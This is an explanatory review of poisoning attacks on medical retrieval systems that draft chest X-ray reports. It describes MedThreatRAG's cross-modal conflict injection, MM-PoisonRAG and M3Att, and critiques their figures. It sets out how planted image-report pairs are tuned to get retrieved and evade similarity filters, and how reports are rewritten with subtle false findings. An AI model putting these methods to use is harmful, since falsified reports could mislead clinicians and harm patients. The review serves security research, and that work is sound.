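# Contradictory image-report pairs in medical retrieval systems: attacks on report generation and checks against them

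## How does a system write a radiology report from retrieved cases?

Retrieval-augmented report generation drafts a radiology report for a new scan using the reports that radiologists wrote on similar past scans. The system looks up these scans in a store of past images and their reports, usually called the knowledge base. This is a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the general name for producing text with the help of items looked up in an external store. Much of the research deals with chest X-rays, because researchers can get large collections of them with reports attached. Since the draft depends on what the knowledge base contains, someone who can add false cases to it may be able to put a false finding into a new patient's report.

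### What a chest X-ray report contains

The chest X-ray is the most common medical imaging study in the world, according to *MIMIC-CXR, a de-identified publicly available database of chest radiographs with free-text reports* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019). Doctors order it to look for heart and lung disease and to check that pacemakers and tubes are in the right place. A radiologist views the images, usually one from the front and one from the side, and dictates a report. The findings section lists what the radiologist observed, both normal and abnormal, and the impression summarizes the most important observations. A short findings section might read: "Heart size normal. Small left pleural effusion. No pneumothorax." A pleural effusion is fluid between the lung and the chest wall, and a pneumothorax is air in the same space.

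Radiologists record what they looked for and did not find, as in "No pneumothorax", and they often hedge. Demner-Fushman, Shooshan and colleagues, in *Annotation of Chest Radiology Reports for Indexing and Retrieval*, quote a report on a blunted lung angle that "may represent persistent left pleural effusion versus pleural scarring". Software can easily misread such text. The team tried two automatic indexing tools on 3,955 chest X-ray reports. Excluding trivial terms, only 29% of the first tool's terms were correct, which they attributed to its failure to handle negation. The second tool skipped negated terms, and 73% of its terms were correct.

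Researchers often convert reports into labels before counting anything. CheXpert, a widely used labelling program, reads a report and marks 14 categories, 13 diseases and "no finding". *Designing a computer-assisted diagnosis system for cardiomegaly detection and radiology report generation* explains that in the MIMIC-CXR label files, 1 means a positive mention, 0 a negative one and −1 an ambiguous one, while a blank means that the report does not mention the condition. Researchers choose how to treat the ambiguous mentions. *RTEX*, a system for ranking and captioning X-ray exams, counts ambiguous mentions such as "possible effusion" as positive, while *When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) counts them as negative.

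### Images and texts in one space

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation* (Mehmood, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes the common design. A vision encoder turns the X-ray into numerical features, an adapter converts these into the form a language model uses for words, and the language model then writes the report piece by piece. Such models make two kinds of error. They omit a finding that the image shows, or they state one that it does not, which researchers call a hallucination.

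Searching the knowledge base takes a different tool, a pair of encoders, one for images and one for texts. Each encoder outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its input. Developers train the two together on images with their own reports or captions. BiomedCLIP, a medical pair of encoders that comes up often in this research, learned from 15 million figures and captions in PubMed articles. The training objective, in the form that Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Medusa*, write it, is

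loss = −log [ exp(sim(e, k₊)) / Σⱼ exp(sim(e, kⱼ)) ]

Here e is the embedding of an image, k₊ is the embedding of the text that belongs with it, and the sum runs over all the texts in the comparison. The loss is small when the image is much more similar to its own text than to the others. After enough training, images and texts about the same thing lie close together in a shared space. Mehmood and colleagues write that the model learns which report goes with which image but doesn't learn why they match.

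The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖), where ‖a‖ = √(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

Cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1 and depends only on the directions of the two embeddings. For example, suppose an X-ray has the toy embedding (2, 1, 2) and two reports, A and B, have the embeddings (2, 2, 1) and (−2, 2, 1). All three embeddings have length 3. The dot product of the X-ray and A is 4 + 2 + 2 = 8, so their cosine is 8/(3 × 3), or about 0.89. For B the dot product is −4 + 2 + 2 = 0, so the cosine is 0. A search would return report A. Doubling every number in A's embedding would not change its cosine, since its direction would stay the same.

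Real embeddings are much longer than three numbers (768 is one common length), and real scores are far less spread out. Idoko and colleagues used BiomedCLIP to compare 100 chest X-ray studies with a pool of 400 others. The best match for each study had a cosine between 0.860 and 0.979. Almost all chest X-rays resemble one another because they show the same ribs, heart and lungs from much the same angle.

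### One X-ray through the pipeline

Suppose a patient's X-ray shows a small left pleural effusion. The system of Saji, Shamsudeen and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced vision language framework for medical report generation using agent-based retrieval*, would deal with it as follows. An older report generator, R2Gen, extracts visual features from the image and writes a preliminary report. A text encoder turns that preliminary report into an embedding. The system now has two embeddings for the patient, one from the image and one from the draft, and it compares both with every stored case:

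score = cosine(new image, stored image) + cosine(draft report, stored report)

Suppose one stored case has an image similarity of 0.95 and a text similarity of 0.60, for a total of 1.55, and another has 0.92 and 0.75, for a total of 1.67. The second case ranks higher although its image is slightly less like the patient's. The system passes the reports from the top few cases, together with the preliminary report, to the language model Zephyr 7B, which writes the final report.

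Many pipelines rerank the retrieved cases before writing the report. The initial search is quick because it only compares embeddings, most of which the system has computed in advance. The reranker, a slower model, scores each case on the short list against the query again and keeps the best. *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical pipeline with a retriever, a vision-language model as reranker and another as generator. The reranker scores cases for relevance, so it can keep a highly relevant case with a false report.

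Designs differ most in what the final model receives. Zephyr 7B never receives the patient's X-ray. The image affects the final text only through R2Gen's draft and the choice of similar cases, so Zephyr cannot check a false sentence in a retrieved report directly against the image. The system in *Fact-Aware Multimodal Retrieval Augmentation for Accurate Medical Radiology Report Generation* (2024) retrieves the single most relevant report and passes it, along with the new image, to a model fine-tuned for the purpose. That model has the inputs it needs to detect a disagreement between the report and the image, but whether it does so has to be tested.

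*RA-RRG* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to break reports into short key phrases, leaving out comparisons with earlier scans, and stores the phrases in place of the reports. For a new X-ray, the system retrieves matching phrases, and GPT-4o turns them into a report, again without the image. *EviAgent* (2026) keeps 14 knowledge bases, one for each CheXpert category, with 50 selected cases in each, and searches only those for suspected conditions. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (2026) requires the draft to cite the past cases behind it and has the system refuse when its confidence is low. These citations let a radiologist look up the source of a sentence, which helps only if the source is sound.

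### Why developers add retrieval

One reason to use retrieval is that the system can take less computing time to train. Park and colleagues trained theirs in 18 GPU-hours, compared with more than 200 for comparable multimodal models. It scored 58.5 on a standard measure of clinical findings, and the best of those models scored 58.1. Another reason is that the store of cases is easy to update. Saji and colleagues point out that a hospital could add to the store and refresh its index without changing R2Gen. This also makes the store attractive to an attacker, because new cases affect the output without anyone retraining or re-examining the model.

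Retrieval can also greatly improve the reports. Idoko and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5, a general-purpose vision-language model, the reports of the three most similar studies, and its score for clinical findings doubled from 0.201 to 0.402. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured the factual consistency of GPT-4o's reports with and without an untampered knowledge base. Retrieval raised it from 8% to 74% on IU X-ray, the smaller of the two main datasets, and from 19% to 31% on MIMIC-CXR. The gain on IU X-ray is so large that part of it may come from showing the model how that dataset's reports are usually written, but the comparison does not separate writing style from clinical content.

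These gains may not carry over to other datasets. *Retrieval-Grounded Multi-View Reasoning for Clinically Reliable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a system that scored 0.483 on clinical labels in MIMIC-CXR, 0.202 in IU X-ray, and 0.071 on 22 examinations from outside both. The paper starts from a problem that Park and colleagues also raise, and that occurs even without an attack: a retrieved report can come from a very similar image and still be wrong about the new patient.

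### The two datasets

MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 imaging studies of 65,379 patients, all seen in the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016. Radiologists wrote the reports during ordinary care. Johnson and colleagues removed names, dates and other identifying details but did not filter the images for quality, so some show badly positioned patients or cropped chests. Researchers must register, complete a course on human-subjects research and sign a data use agreement before downloading the collection.

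IU X-ray, which some papers call OpenI, is much smaller, and anyone can download it from the US National Library of Medicine. Demner-Fushman, Kohli and colleagues collected 3,996 reports and 8,121 images from hospitals in Indiana, as described in *Preparing a collection of radiology examinations for distribution and retrieval* (2016). The version that most studies use has 7,470 images and 3,955 reports, according to the review *Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering*. The software that removed personal details removed too much text, which made a few findings unreadable, and strings of X's replace the missing words.

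In a typical experiment, researchers load one part of a dataset into the knowledge base and treat the other part as new patients. Saji and colleagues split theirs 80 to 20 and kept all of each patient's images in the same part. Both datasets are American and contain only chest X-rays, so results on them are weak evidence of how a system would perform on CT scans, mammograms or images from hospitals in other countries.

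### The measures

Precision, recall and F1 appear in nearly every study. Suppose 20 of 100 X-rays show an effusion, and the system reports an effusion in 16 of the 100 and is right about 12 of those.

- Precision is the share of reported findings that are correct: 12/16 = 0.75.
- Recall is the share of real findings that the system reports: 12/20 = 0.60.
- F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.67.

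Precision, recall and F1 can measure very different things, depending on what the researchers count. Idoko and colleagues count clinical findings, using a labelling program. Zuo and colleagues score answers to clinical questions about an image. Saji and colleagues count words that the generated report shares with the radiologist's, and they warn that this is not direct evidence of clinical correctness. For example, if the radiologist wrote "there is no pleural effusion" and the system writes "there is pleural effusion", all four of the system's words match (precision 1.0), and they cover four of the radiologist's five (recall 0.8). The F1 is 0.89 even though the two reports contradict each other, so a word-overlap measure could easily miss a successful attack.

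Studies of attacks also need to measure whether the planted material gets retrieved. The retrieval success rate at k is the share of queries whose top k retrieved items include at least one planted pair. If a system fetches three cases for each of 100 patients, and 40 of those patients get at least one planted case, the rate at k = 3 is 40%. A high rate does not by itself mean that any report was wrong, because the generator may ignore the planted case, or two genuine ones may outweigh it.

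### Conflict pairs and the points of attack

A conflict pair is a stored image and report that contradict each other on a clinical finding. For example, the X-ray shows a pleural effusion, but the report stored with it says "No pleural effusion." When a new patient with an effusion arrives, a system that searches by image finds the stored X-ray because the two X-rays look alike. It retrieves the report too, so the generator receives text that falsely denies the effusion. MedThreatRAG, the attack framework of Zuo and colleagues, plants pairs of this kind.

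A conflict pair differs from an ordinary bad match, in which the stored report correctly describes its own image but not the patient's. For example, the system may retrieve a healthy person's X-ray, with a correct report that says "No pleural effusion", for the patient with the effusion. This may do the same harm as a conflict pair, but comparing the stored image with its report would reveal nothing wrong. In a conflict pair, the report contradicts its own image, so a check could in principle find the error before any patient is involved. A similarity filter, which only compares embeddings, is a weak check of this kind.

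The definition has borderline cases. A report that never mentions the effusion omits something important but doesn't contradict the image, and a radiologist who writes "effusion versus scarring" commits to neither. The definition also covers accidental contradictions, which can happen when a report is filed under the wrong patient.

An attacker can interfere with a report-writing system at four points. An attack on the training data corrupts the examples the model learns from, so the model itself becomes faulty. An attack on the patient's image makes small changes to the new X-ray so that the search returns the wrong reports, as Medusa does. An attack on the prompt puts misleading instructions into the text the model receives with the image. An attack on the knowledge base adds false cases to it and leaves the model, the prompt and the patient's X-ray unchanged.

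## What is cross-modal conflict injection, and what did its experiments show?

Cross-modal conflict injection (CMCI) is an attack on the knowledge base of a medical retrieval system. The attacker plants image-report pairs that contradict each other, keeping each pair similar enough to genuine cases that the system still retrieves it. Zuo and colleagues introduced the term in August 2025 for one of the three attacks in MedThreatRAG. The pipeline they attack and much of their mathematics closely resemble those of MM-PoisonRAG, which described an attack on general-purpose systems six months earlier. MM-PoisonRAG also measured the effect of putting a false text on a genuine image with nothing else changed, a test that MedThreatRAG lacks.

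### MM-PoisonRAG

In *MM-PoisonRAG*, Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) attacked systems that use stored pictures and captions to answer everyday questions, such as "What color is the Eiffel Tower?" The retriever, a general-purpose pair of encoders called CLIP, compares the question's embedding with those of the stored images. A vision-language model can then rerank the retrieved image-caption pairs, and a generator answers from the best one or two. The peer-reviewed version appeared in July 2026 in the proceedings of ACL, a conference on language processing.

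In a localized poisoning attack, the attacker tries to make the system give a particular wrong answer to a particular question. To make it answer "red" when asked the color of the Eiffel Tower, for example, the attacker plants a picture of a red Eiffel Tower with a matching caption. An attacker can do this with an ordinary language model and an image generator, without knowing anything about the system's internals. An attacker who has a copy of the retriever can also alter the picture slightly to bring its embedding closer to the question's.

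A globalized poisoning attack is meant to corrupt the answers to all questions at once. Although training pulls matching images and texts together in the embedding space, the images as a group remain some distance from the texts. The attacker exploits this gap by adding an artificial image whose embedding lies among those of the questions. This image is closer to every question than any genuine image is, so the retriever returns it whatever the user asks. The system then answers "Sorry" or gives another useless reply.

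On MultimodalQA, a set of 125 questions, the localized attack with retriever access cut correct answers from 59.2% to 11.2%. The system retrieved the planted pair for 88.8% of the questions and gave the attacker's answer to 56.8%. When the attacker had no access to the system, the attacker's answer came up at most 46.4% of the time. The attack was much less effective on a second dataset, WebQA. With Qwen-VL-Chat as the generator, the system retrieved the planted pair for 99.8% of the questions, but the attacker's answers scored only 19.1%. Ha and colleagues attribute this to the second pair that the generator receives on WebQA, which gives it a chance to recover. The system also scored only 21.3% on WebQA before the attack, compared with 17.6% after it.

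According to the abstract, a single planted pair can reduce accuracy to 0%. That result required full access to the retriever, the reranker and the generator, and one model did both the reranking and the generating. When LLaVA reranked and Qwen-VL-Chat generated, the same attack lowered accuracy on MultimodalQA only from 49.6% to 47.2%. The localized attack kept more of its effect in this setup.

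Even at one per question, the planted pairs may also have made up a large share of the knowledge base. In the first version of the paper, the knowledge base for MultimodalQA held 229 genuine pairs. If the team planted the pairs for all 125 questions together, they made up about 35% of the enlarged knowledge base.

The pairs in the localized attack contain false information, but they are not conflict pairs, because the attacker generates each image from its caption and the two agree. Unsurprisingly, a similarity filter set to reject 5% of genuine pairs caught none of them. It also caught none of the pairs from the globalized attack, because the attackers had moved those images towards the text embeddings. A second detector looked for odd wording and signs of image tampering. It caught 10.4% of the pairs from the localized attack without access, but only 3.2% and 4.0% from the two versions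 of the globalized attack, which it flagged less often than genuine pairs.

The experiment that came closest to testing a conflict pair was a control in which Ha and colleagues attached the false caption to the genuine picture and planted the pair. Because the planted and genuine pairs had the same picture, the picture gave neither an advantage in retrieval. The system retrieved the planted pair for 43.2% of the questions, and its retrieval of the genuine pair fell from 83.2% to 48.0%. But its answers were as good as before, with 60.0% correct, and the attacker's answer appeared only 4.8% of the time. Ha and colleagues conclude that an attacker has to change the picture as well as the text.

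The likely explanation is that the generator received the picture along with the false caption and could get the right answer from the picture. This may not carry over to medicine. A system like that of Saji and colleagues gives its final model only the text of the retrieved reports, so the model would have no picture to use. Even a model that receives the stored X-ray may misread it and follow the report instead. Still, the control gives a reason not to assume that a contradiction will mislead the generator just because the system retrieves it.

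### The semi-open attacker

MedThreatRAG applies the attack to chest X-rays. Zuo and colleagues assume a "semi-open" setting, in which the attacker cannot read or edit the knowledge base directly but can add image-report pairs by a permitted route, such as a periodic update, a user contribution or an automated import. They simulated this setting and named no hospital system that accepts cases this way.

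The textual attack attaches a false report to an image, for example by reversing a negation. If the image is genuine, this already produces a conflict pair. The visual attack plants synthetic chest X-rays made with an image generator fine-tuned on X-rays from Boston. It tunes one image to be similar to many clinical questions, much as MM-PoisonRAG's globalized attack does. Cross-modal conflict injection (CMCI) adjusts the image and the report together.

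The semi-open attacker has no access to the model's internal parameters, but the optimization for CMCI needs either those parameters or a copy of similar models. It uses them to calculate repeatedly how a small change to the image or text would affect the encoders and the model's answer. An attacker could plausibly use a copy, since CLIP and LLaVA-Med are both public, and Ha and colleagues found that pictures tuned against one retriever often worked against others. Zuo and colleagues do not say which of their results depend on access to the parameters, or test whether pairs tuned on one medical system work on another.

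### The objective

CMCI scores a candidate pair with a weighted sum of two terms and then changes the pair to raise the score:

score = w₁ × cos(image, report) + w₂ × log P(wrong answer | question, image, report)

The first term is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the planted image and its own report. Raising it makes the two look as if they belong together. The second term is the log probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen wrong answer when it receives the clinical question and the planted pair. The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each term counts.

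If both weights are 1, a candidate's score is its cosine plus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives the wrong answer. Candidate A has a cosine of 0.90 and a wrong-answer probability of 0.10, so its score is 0.90 − 2.30 = −1.40. Candidate B has a cosine of 0.80 and a wrong-answer probability of 0.50, so its score is 0.80 − 0.69 = 0.11. The attacker would prefer B because it misleads the model far more often, even though it looks slightly less well matched. A much larger w₁, the weight on the cosine, would reverse the choice.

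The first term is exactly the quantity that a similarity filter measures, so raising it should help a pair pass the filter. It helps less with retrieval, because the retriever compares stored pairs with the new patient's image and question, and a pair's image and report can match each other perfectly without resembling any new patient's case. CMCI also limits how far the planted image may move from the original X-ray. This limit probably does more to keep the pair retrievable, because an X-ray that has barely changed will still resemble other X-rays of the same kind.

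Neither term measures contradiction, despite the attack's name. The second term rewards any pair that produces the wrong answer. A report that denies a visible effusion might produce one, but so might a garbled report or one with a hidden instruction. Zuo and colleagues describe the false text in their textual attack as "adversarial text instructions". In their equations, they adjust the numerical representation of the text, but they do not explain how they turn the result back into a readable report. Without examples of the planted reports, a radiologist could not tell how many of them state a false finding in ordinary clinical language.

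### The results

The team tested LLaVA-Med-1.5, a vision-language model adapted to medicine, and Qwen-VL, a general-purpose one, on questions about IU X-ray and MIMIC-CXR images. They ran each model without retrieval, with an untampered knowledge base, and with text, image or mixed attacks at poison rates of 15% and 35%. The F1 scores, in percent, were as follows.

| Condition | LLaVA-Med, IU X-ray | LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, IU X-ray | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
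|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 58.00 | 88.37 | 53.63 | 75.54 |
| Untampered retrieval | 79.02 | 91.45 | 72.46 | 85.98 |
| Text attack, 15% | 60.40 | 92.62 | 66.80 | 80.36 |
| Image attack, 15% | 71.12 | 85.84 | 68.75 | 81.84 |
| Mixed attack, 15% | 59.26 | 80.99 | 65.24 | 78.25 |
| Text attack, 35% | 53.73 | 86.28 | 60.42 | 72.34 |
| Image attack, 35% | 67.17 | 84.22 | 64.14 | 76.54 |
| Mixed attack, 35% | 51.36 | 74.93 | 57.35 | 68.19 |

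LLaVA-Med's score on IU X-ray fell the most, from 79.02 to 51.36. The abstract gives this drop as 27.66%, which is the difference in percentage points; relative to the starting score, the drop is 35%. On MIMIC-CXR, LLaVA-Med's score fell by 16.52 points. Qwen-VL's score fell by 15.11 points on IU X-ray and 17.79 on MIMIC-CXR.

If these figures are right, a badly poisoned knowledge base makes a system slightly worse than one with no retrieval at all. Under the heaviest attack, F1 fell below the no-retrieval score for LLaVA-Med on both datasets and for Qwen-VL on MIMIC-CXR, but stayed 3.72 points above it for Qwen-VL on IU X-ray. Accuracy, the share of all answers that were correct, was between 2 and 5.4 points lower than with no retrieval in all four cases.

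### The missing row for conflict injection

According to the abstract, CMCI caused the most severe degradation, but no row in the tables has that name. The rows cover text attacks, image attacks and "mixed" attacks, which the prose calls "multi-modal". "Mixed" could mean pairs made with the CMCI objective, or it could mean a knowledge base that contains some text attacks and some image attacks, in which case the team never measured CMCI.

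Even if the mixed rows do consist of CMCI pairs, they don't isolate the effect of contradiction. The planted images and reports both differ from the originals, and adding so many pairs could do damage just by crowding out useful cases. A cleaner experiment would plant the same X-rays in two runs, once with their true reports and once with contradictory ones, with everything else, including the rate, unchanged. Any difference in wrong answers would then be due to the false reports.

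MedThreatRAG's text attack, which pairs images with false reports, is the closest to this. At 35%, it lowered LLaVA-Med's score on IU X-ray from 79.02 to 53.73, and the mixed attack lowered it only 2.37 points further. Most of the damage on that dataset therefore seems to come from false text, the opposite of what Ha and colleagues found with everyday pictures. LLaVA-Med scored just 58.00 on IU X-ray without retrieved reports, so it may have relied heavily on them. On MIMIC-CXR, where it did well without them, the 35% text attack lowered its score by 5.17 points. Models may follow false reports mainly when they cannot read the images themselves, but with only two datasets this is a guess.

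Zuo and colleagues describe the combination of text and image attacks as synergistic. At 35%, the mixed attack did more damage than the separate text and image attacks added together in one of the four comparisons, LLaVA-Med on MIMIC-CXR. It did less damage in the other three. This is a demanding test if the mixed attack used the same total number of planted pairs as each separate attack, but the tables contain no other evidence of synergy.

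### Poison rates and the single injection

Zuo and colleagues call 35% a "minimal perturbation density", but it is very large if it means the share of the knowledge base that the attacker planted. With 10,000 genuine pairs in the knowledge base, an attacker would have to add about 5,400 planted pairs to reach 35%, and about 1,800 to reach 15%. A hospital that accepted thousands of cases from one source would have good reason to inspect them, even without a special check in place.

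At such rates, even poorly made planted pairs would often be retrieved. If a system retrieves three pairs and the planted ones are no more likely to be chosen than any others, the chance of retrieving at least one is 1 − 0.65³, or about 73%, at a poison rate of 35%. At 15% it is about 39%. Zuo and colleagues report no retrieval success rate, so readers cannot tell how much the optimization improved on chance.

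MedThreatRAG nevertheless concludes that "even a single adversarial knowledge injection" can steer the output, though none of its experiments plants just one pair. Ha and colleagues did test single planted pairs, with the qualifications above, and the claim may be carried over from that work. A single pair could matter in principle, for instance if a new patient's X-ray were very close to the planted one. But the measured results in MedThreatRAG apply to an attacker who controls a large part of the store.

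### Evasion of filters

The abstract also says that the contradictions remain plausible enough to evade conventional filters. The support for this claim is a constraint in the threat model that requires an altered pair to stay close to the genuine pair it came from. As written, the constraint sets a small upper limit on a measure such as cosine similarity, which would force the two pairs to be unlike each other. The team presumably meant to limit a distance.

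Even a corrected constraint would not test whether a planted pair can pass a similarity filter. The constraint compares the planted pair with its original, which the hospital does not have, whereas a similarity filter compares an image with its own report. Zuo and colleagues ran no filter on their planted pairs and asked no radiologist to look at them. In the main text, they cite a plot of the embeddings as evidence that the planted samples lie close to the texts, but the plot's caption says that the malicious images lie closer to the genuine images.

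The team did not test the claim that its pairs get past a similarity filter, though it could easily have run one and reported how many pairs it caught, as Ha and colleagues did. The claim may well be true, since the first term of the objective raises the similarity score that such a filter uses. The paper's closing recommendations include signed provenance logs and a score for contradictions between image and text, but the team did not test these either.

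### Errors in the reported figures

Several numbers in the prose do not match the tables. Zuo and colleagues write that the F1 of LLaVA-Med on IU X-ray falls "from 58.00 (clean) to 47.08". However, 47.08 is the precision under the heaviest attack, and the F1 is 51.36. The starting figure is also wrong, because 58.00 is the score without retrieval. The same passage gives the F1 under the 35% image attack as 59.10, which is the recall from the text attack. The correct F1 is 67.17.

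The mistake affects the paper's argument that Qwen-VL did worst in all attack scenarios because it lacks medical training. As evidence, the paper compares Qwen-VL's 57.35 on IU X-ray with LLaVA-Med's 47.08, but 57.35 is higher than both 47.08 and the correct figure of 51.36. Qwen-VL lost about half as much as LLaVA-Med on that dataset and slightly more on the other, so the tables do not show that medical training protects a model.

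The tables also contain an odd result. Under the 15% text attack on MIMIC-CXR, LLaVA-Med's precision rose from 90.91 to 93.07 and its recall from 92.00 to 92.17, but its accuracy fell from 89.81 to 81.79. On a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, these gains in precision and recall would mean fewer false alarms and fewer misses, so accuracy would have to rise. The team may have averaged the measures in an unusual way or changed the test set, but they don't report doing either.

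The component test has a similar problem. To find the weakest part of the pipeline, the team applied 15% mixed poisoning separately to the retriever, the reranker and the generator. LLaVA-Med's F1 scores on IU X-ray were 56.61, 57.37 and 55.15 respectively, and the team concluded that the generator is the most vulnerable. But all three scores are lower than the 59.26 of the full 15% mixed attack, so poisoning one component apparently did more harm than the whole attack. On MIMIC-CXR, the full attack did more harm, as expected, with a score of 80.99 compared with 85.18 to 86.42 for single components.

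The component F1 scores also don't match their reported precision and recall, whereas those in the main tables do, apart from small rounding differences. For the generator on IU X-ray, the precision of 52.73 and recall of 63.18 give an F1 of 57.48, not 55.15. Recalculating all three gives 57.04 for the retriever, 57.20 for the reranker and 57.48 for the generator. This moves the generator from the most affected component to the least, though the differences are so small that another run could easily change the order. Accuracy favours the original conclusion, but only by about 2 points on each dataset. It is also unclear what poisoning the generator means here, since the semi-open attacker cannot tamper with it.

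Aston University, where one of the co-authors works, lists the work by Zuo and colleagues as a preprint. These errors have not prompted a change in the listed abstract, which is lightly reworded but repeats the 27.66% and 51.36% figures. Those figures match the main table. The direction of the main result is also credible, because mixed poisoning lowered F1 and accuracy for both models on both datasets, and the higher poisoning rate always lowered them further. The exact sizes of the drops are much less trustworthy until someone repeats the experiment.

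### Answers and reports

All of these scores are for question answering, in which the system answers a question about an X-ray and the team marks the answer against a reference. A radiology report covers many findings, and nobody tells the model in advance which one to check. A false retrieved statement could end up in the report beside ten correct ones, or the model could leave it out. The 27.66-point fall therefore cannot be converted into a number of false findings per report.

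Zuo and colleagues add two worked examples. In one, LLaVA-Med first identifies consolidation, a sign of pneumonia, in the right lower lobe, but after poisoning it answers that the lungs appear clear. A conflict pair could put this kind of error into a report. In the other, the poisoned model mistakes one type of brain tumour for another, although neither of the two datasets contains brain scans. Evidence on written reports has to come from other work, such as that of Yang and colleagues, whose attack produced clinically plausible but incorrect text.

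## What happens to a generated report when the retrieved evidence is false?

A generated report is more likely to contain errors when the system retrieves a false report. Yang and colleagues tested this by planting contradictory image-report pairs that made up less than 1% of the knowledge base. GPT-5 wrote fully accurate reports noticeably less often for patients whose search returned a planted pair. It also received each patient's X-ray, so it could in principle have caught the error, but experiments on chest X-rays show that models mostly follow the text when it disagrees with the image.

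### An attacker who does not know the patients

Yang and colleagues' attack, M3Att, assumes an attacker who doesn't know which X-rays will come in, cannot see what the system retrieves and has no access to the generator's parameters. MedThreatRAG's attacker tunes planted pairs to a known clinical question and adds far more of them than M3Att's does. M3Att's attacker does need a small sample of cases similar to those in the knowledge base, which the team argues someone could collect by using the system and keeping the cases it returns.

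M3Att uses the image to get the pair retrieved and puts the error in the text, whereas CMCI adjusts the two together. Chest X-rays look so alike that their embeddings form a limited number of dense groups. The attacker finds these groups in a sample of X-rays and slightly alters one X-ray for each group, so that its embedding moves towards the group's centre. A new patient's X-ray will probably belong to one of the groups, and the planted image will then be among its closest matches.

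With CLIP as the retriever on IU X-ray, a planted pair was the top result for 32.56% of queries, in the top three for 60.69%, and in the top five for 75.87%. If planted pairs were no more likely to be retrieved than genuine ones, a 1% poison rate would give about 1%, 3% and 5%, so altering the images greatly increased retrieval. In one example, altering an image raised the share of queries that returned it in the top five from 0.01% to 5%. This is stronger evidence than MedThreatRAG offers that a single planted case can matter, though it only concerns retrieval.

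### Three kinds of false text

One of the three ways M3Att rewrites genuine reports is by changing the severity of a finding. It turns a massive effusion into a moderate one, or an acute problem into a chronic one, so a patient who needs treatment today seems able to wait. It can also increase the severity, turning a normal area of lung into a suspicious density.

An attack can replace the diagnosis in a report with a plausible alternative, a disease that looks similar on the image and is about as likely. For example, it might change viral pneumonia to pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). It can also alter the urgency of the advice. The rewritten report might dismiss a shadow as a likely artifact, postpone an immediate CT scan by six months, or warn that cancer cannot be ruled out when nothing suggests it.

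Yang and colleagues chose errors about severity, rival diagnoses and follow-up because they expect blatant errors to fail. A model trained on a lot of medical text may ignore or correct a report that makes no medical sense. For example, if the attacker swaps the true disease for a random one, the features described in the report will not fit the new diagnosis. Doctors often disagree about the subjects Yang and colleagues chose, so a false statement about one of them conflicts with little that the model has learned.

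The argument that subtle medical errors work better than obvious ones is plausible, but the experiments do not test it. The team compared M3Att with LIAR, an attack from outside medicine that they adapted to retrieve text from images. M3Att lowered performance more than LIAR in most comparisons, but LIAR's planted text comes from a numerical optimization and is not a crude medical error. To test the argument, the team would have had to plant the same images with crudely false reports.

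A report can be blatantly wrong because it makes no medical sense, or because it plainly contradicts the image even though it is medically sensible. "No pleural effusion" is a routine sentence in radiology, and a model can reject it only by reading the X-ray. The argument about medical knowledge therefore gives no reason to think that simple conflict pairs would fail.

In many of M3Att's planted pairs, the report contradicts the image. In the two published examples, the rewritten reports describe a mildly enlarged heart where the originals recorded a normal one, and one also adds slight shadows at the base of the lungs. Both rewrites mostly add mild abnormalities and hide no serious finding, and one still reports a broken catheter exactly as the original did. Other changes, such as a different follow-up interval, do not contradict the image, because follow-up advice does not appear on an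 X-ray.

### The effect on written reports

In the main experiment, the system retrieved one pair for each patient and passed it to the model along with the new X-ray. Three language models (o3, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5) then compared the generated report with the radiologist's. They judged, yes or no, whether all its medical facts were consistent with the radiologist's report and whether it included all the key findings. The factual consistency score is the percentage of yes verdicts on the first question. Because the verdicts are yes or no, a report that calls a small effusion moderate can count the same as one that misses a collapsed lung.

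The table below gives factual consistency scores in percent. The untampered scores are averages over several retrievers, and the "planted" columns cover only queries for which the system retrieved a planted pair.

| Model | IU X-ray, no retrieval | IU X-ray, untampered | IU X-ray, planted | MIMIC-CXR, no retrieval | MIMIC-CXR, untampered | MIMIC-CXR, planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.33 | 74.39 | 55.56 | 18.89 | 31.04 | 19.45 |
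| GPT-5 | 61.11 | 84.94 | 69.44 | 33.33 | 45.19 | 27.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.67 | 78.39 | 56.11 | 17.22 | 39.55 | 27.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.11 | 75.45 | 57.78 | 12.22 | 27.91 | 6.11 |
| LLaVA-Med | 20.00 | 77.94 | 2.78 | 7.22 | 16.15 | 9.45 |

Over all queries, including those that returned a genuine pair, GPT-5 with the CLIP retriever scored 76.93% on IU X-ray and 39.00% on MIMIC-CXR under attack. Completeness also fell. On IU X-ray it was 73.20% with an untampered knowledge base, 63.42% under attack and 55.56% when the system retrieved a planted pair. On MIMIC-CXR it was 45.29%, 37.46% and 26.67%, respectively.

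Retrieving a planted pair was not always worse than retrieving nothing. On IU X-ray, GPT-5 scored 69.44% with a planted pair and 61.11% without retrieval. This can happen because a rewritten report keeps many of its true sentences and still gives the model an example of how reports in that dataset are usually written. On MIMIC-CXR, where retrieval helped less to begin with, GPT-5 did worse with a planted pair than without retrieval. Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse on both datasets. LLaVA-Med, the only model in the group adapted to medicine, fell furthest on IU X-ray, from 77.94% to 2.78%.

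Yang and colleagues also give an average loss of 8.78% compared with untampered retrieval. That figure covers all their tasks, including answering questions about X-rays and classifying images of tissue samples, so it does not estimate how many reports the attack would spoil.

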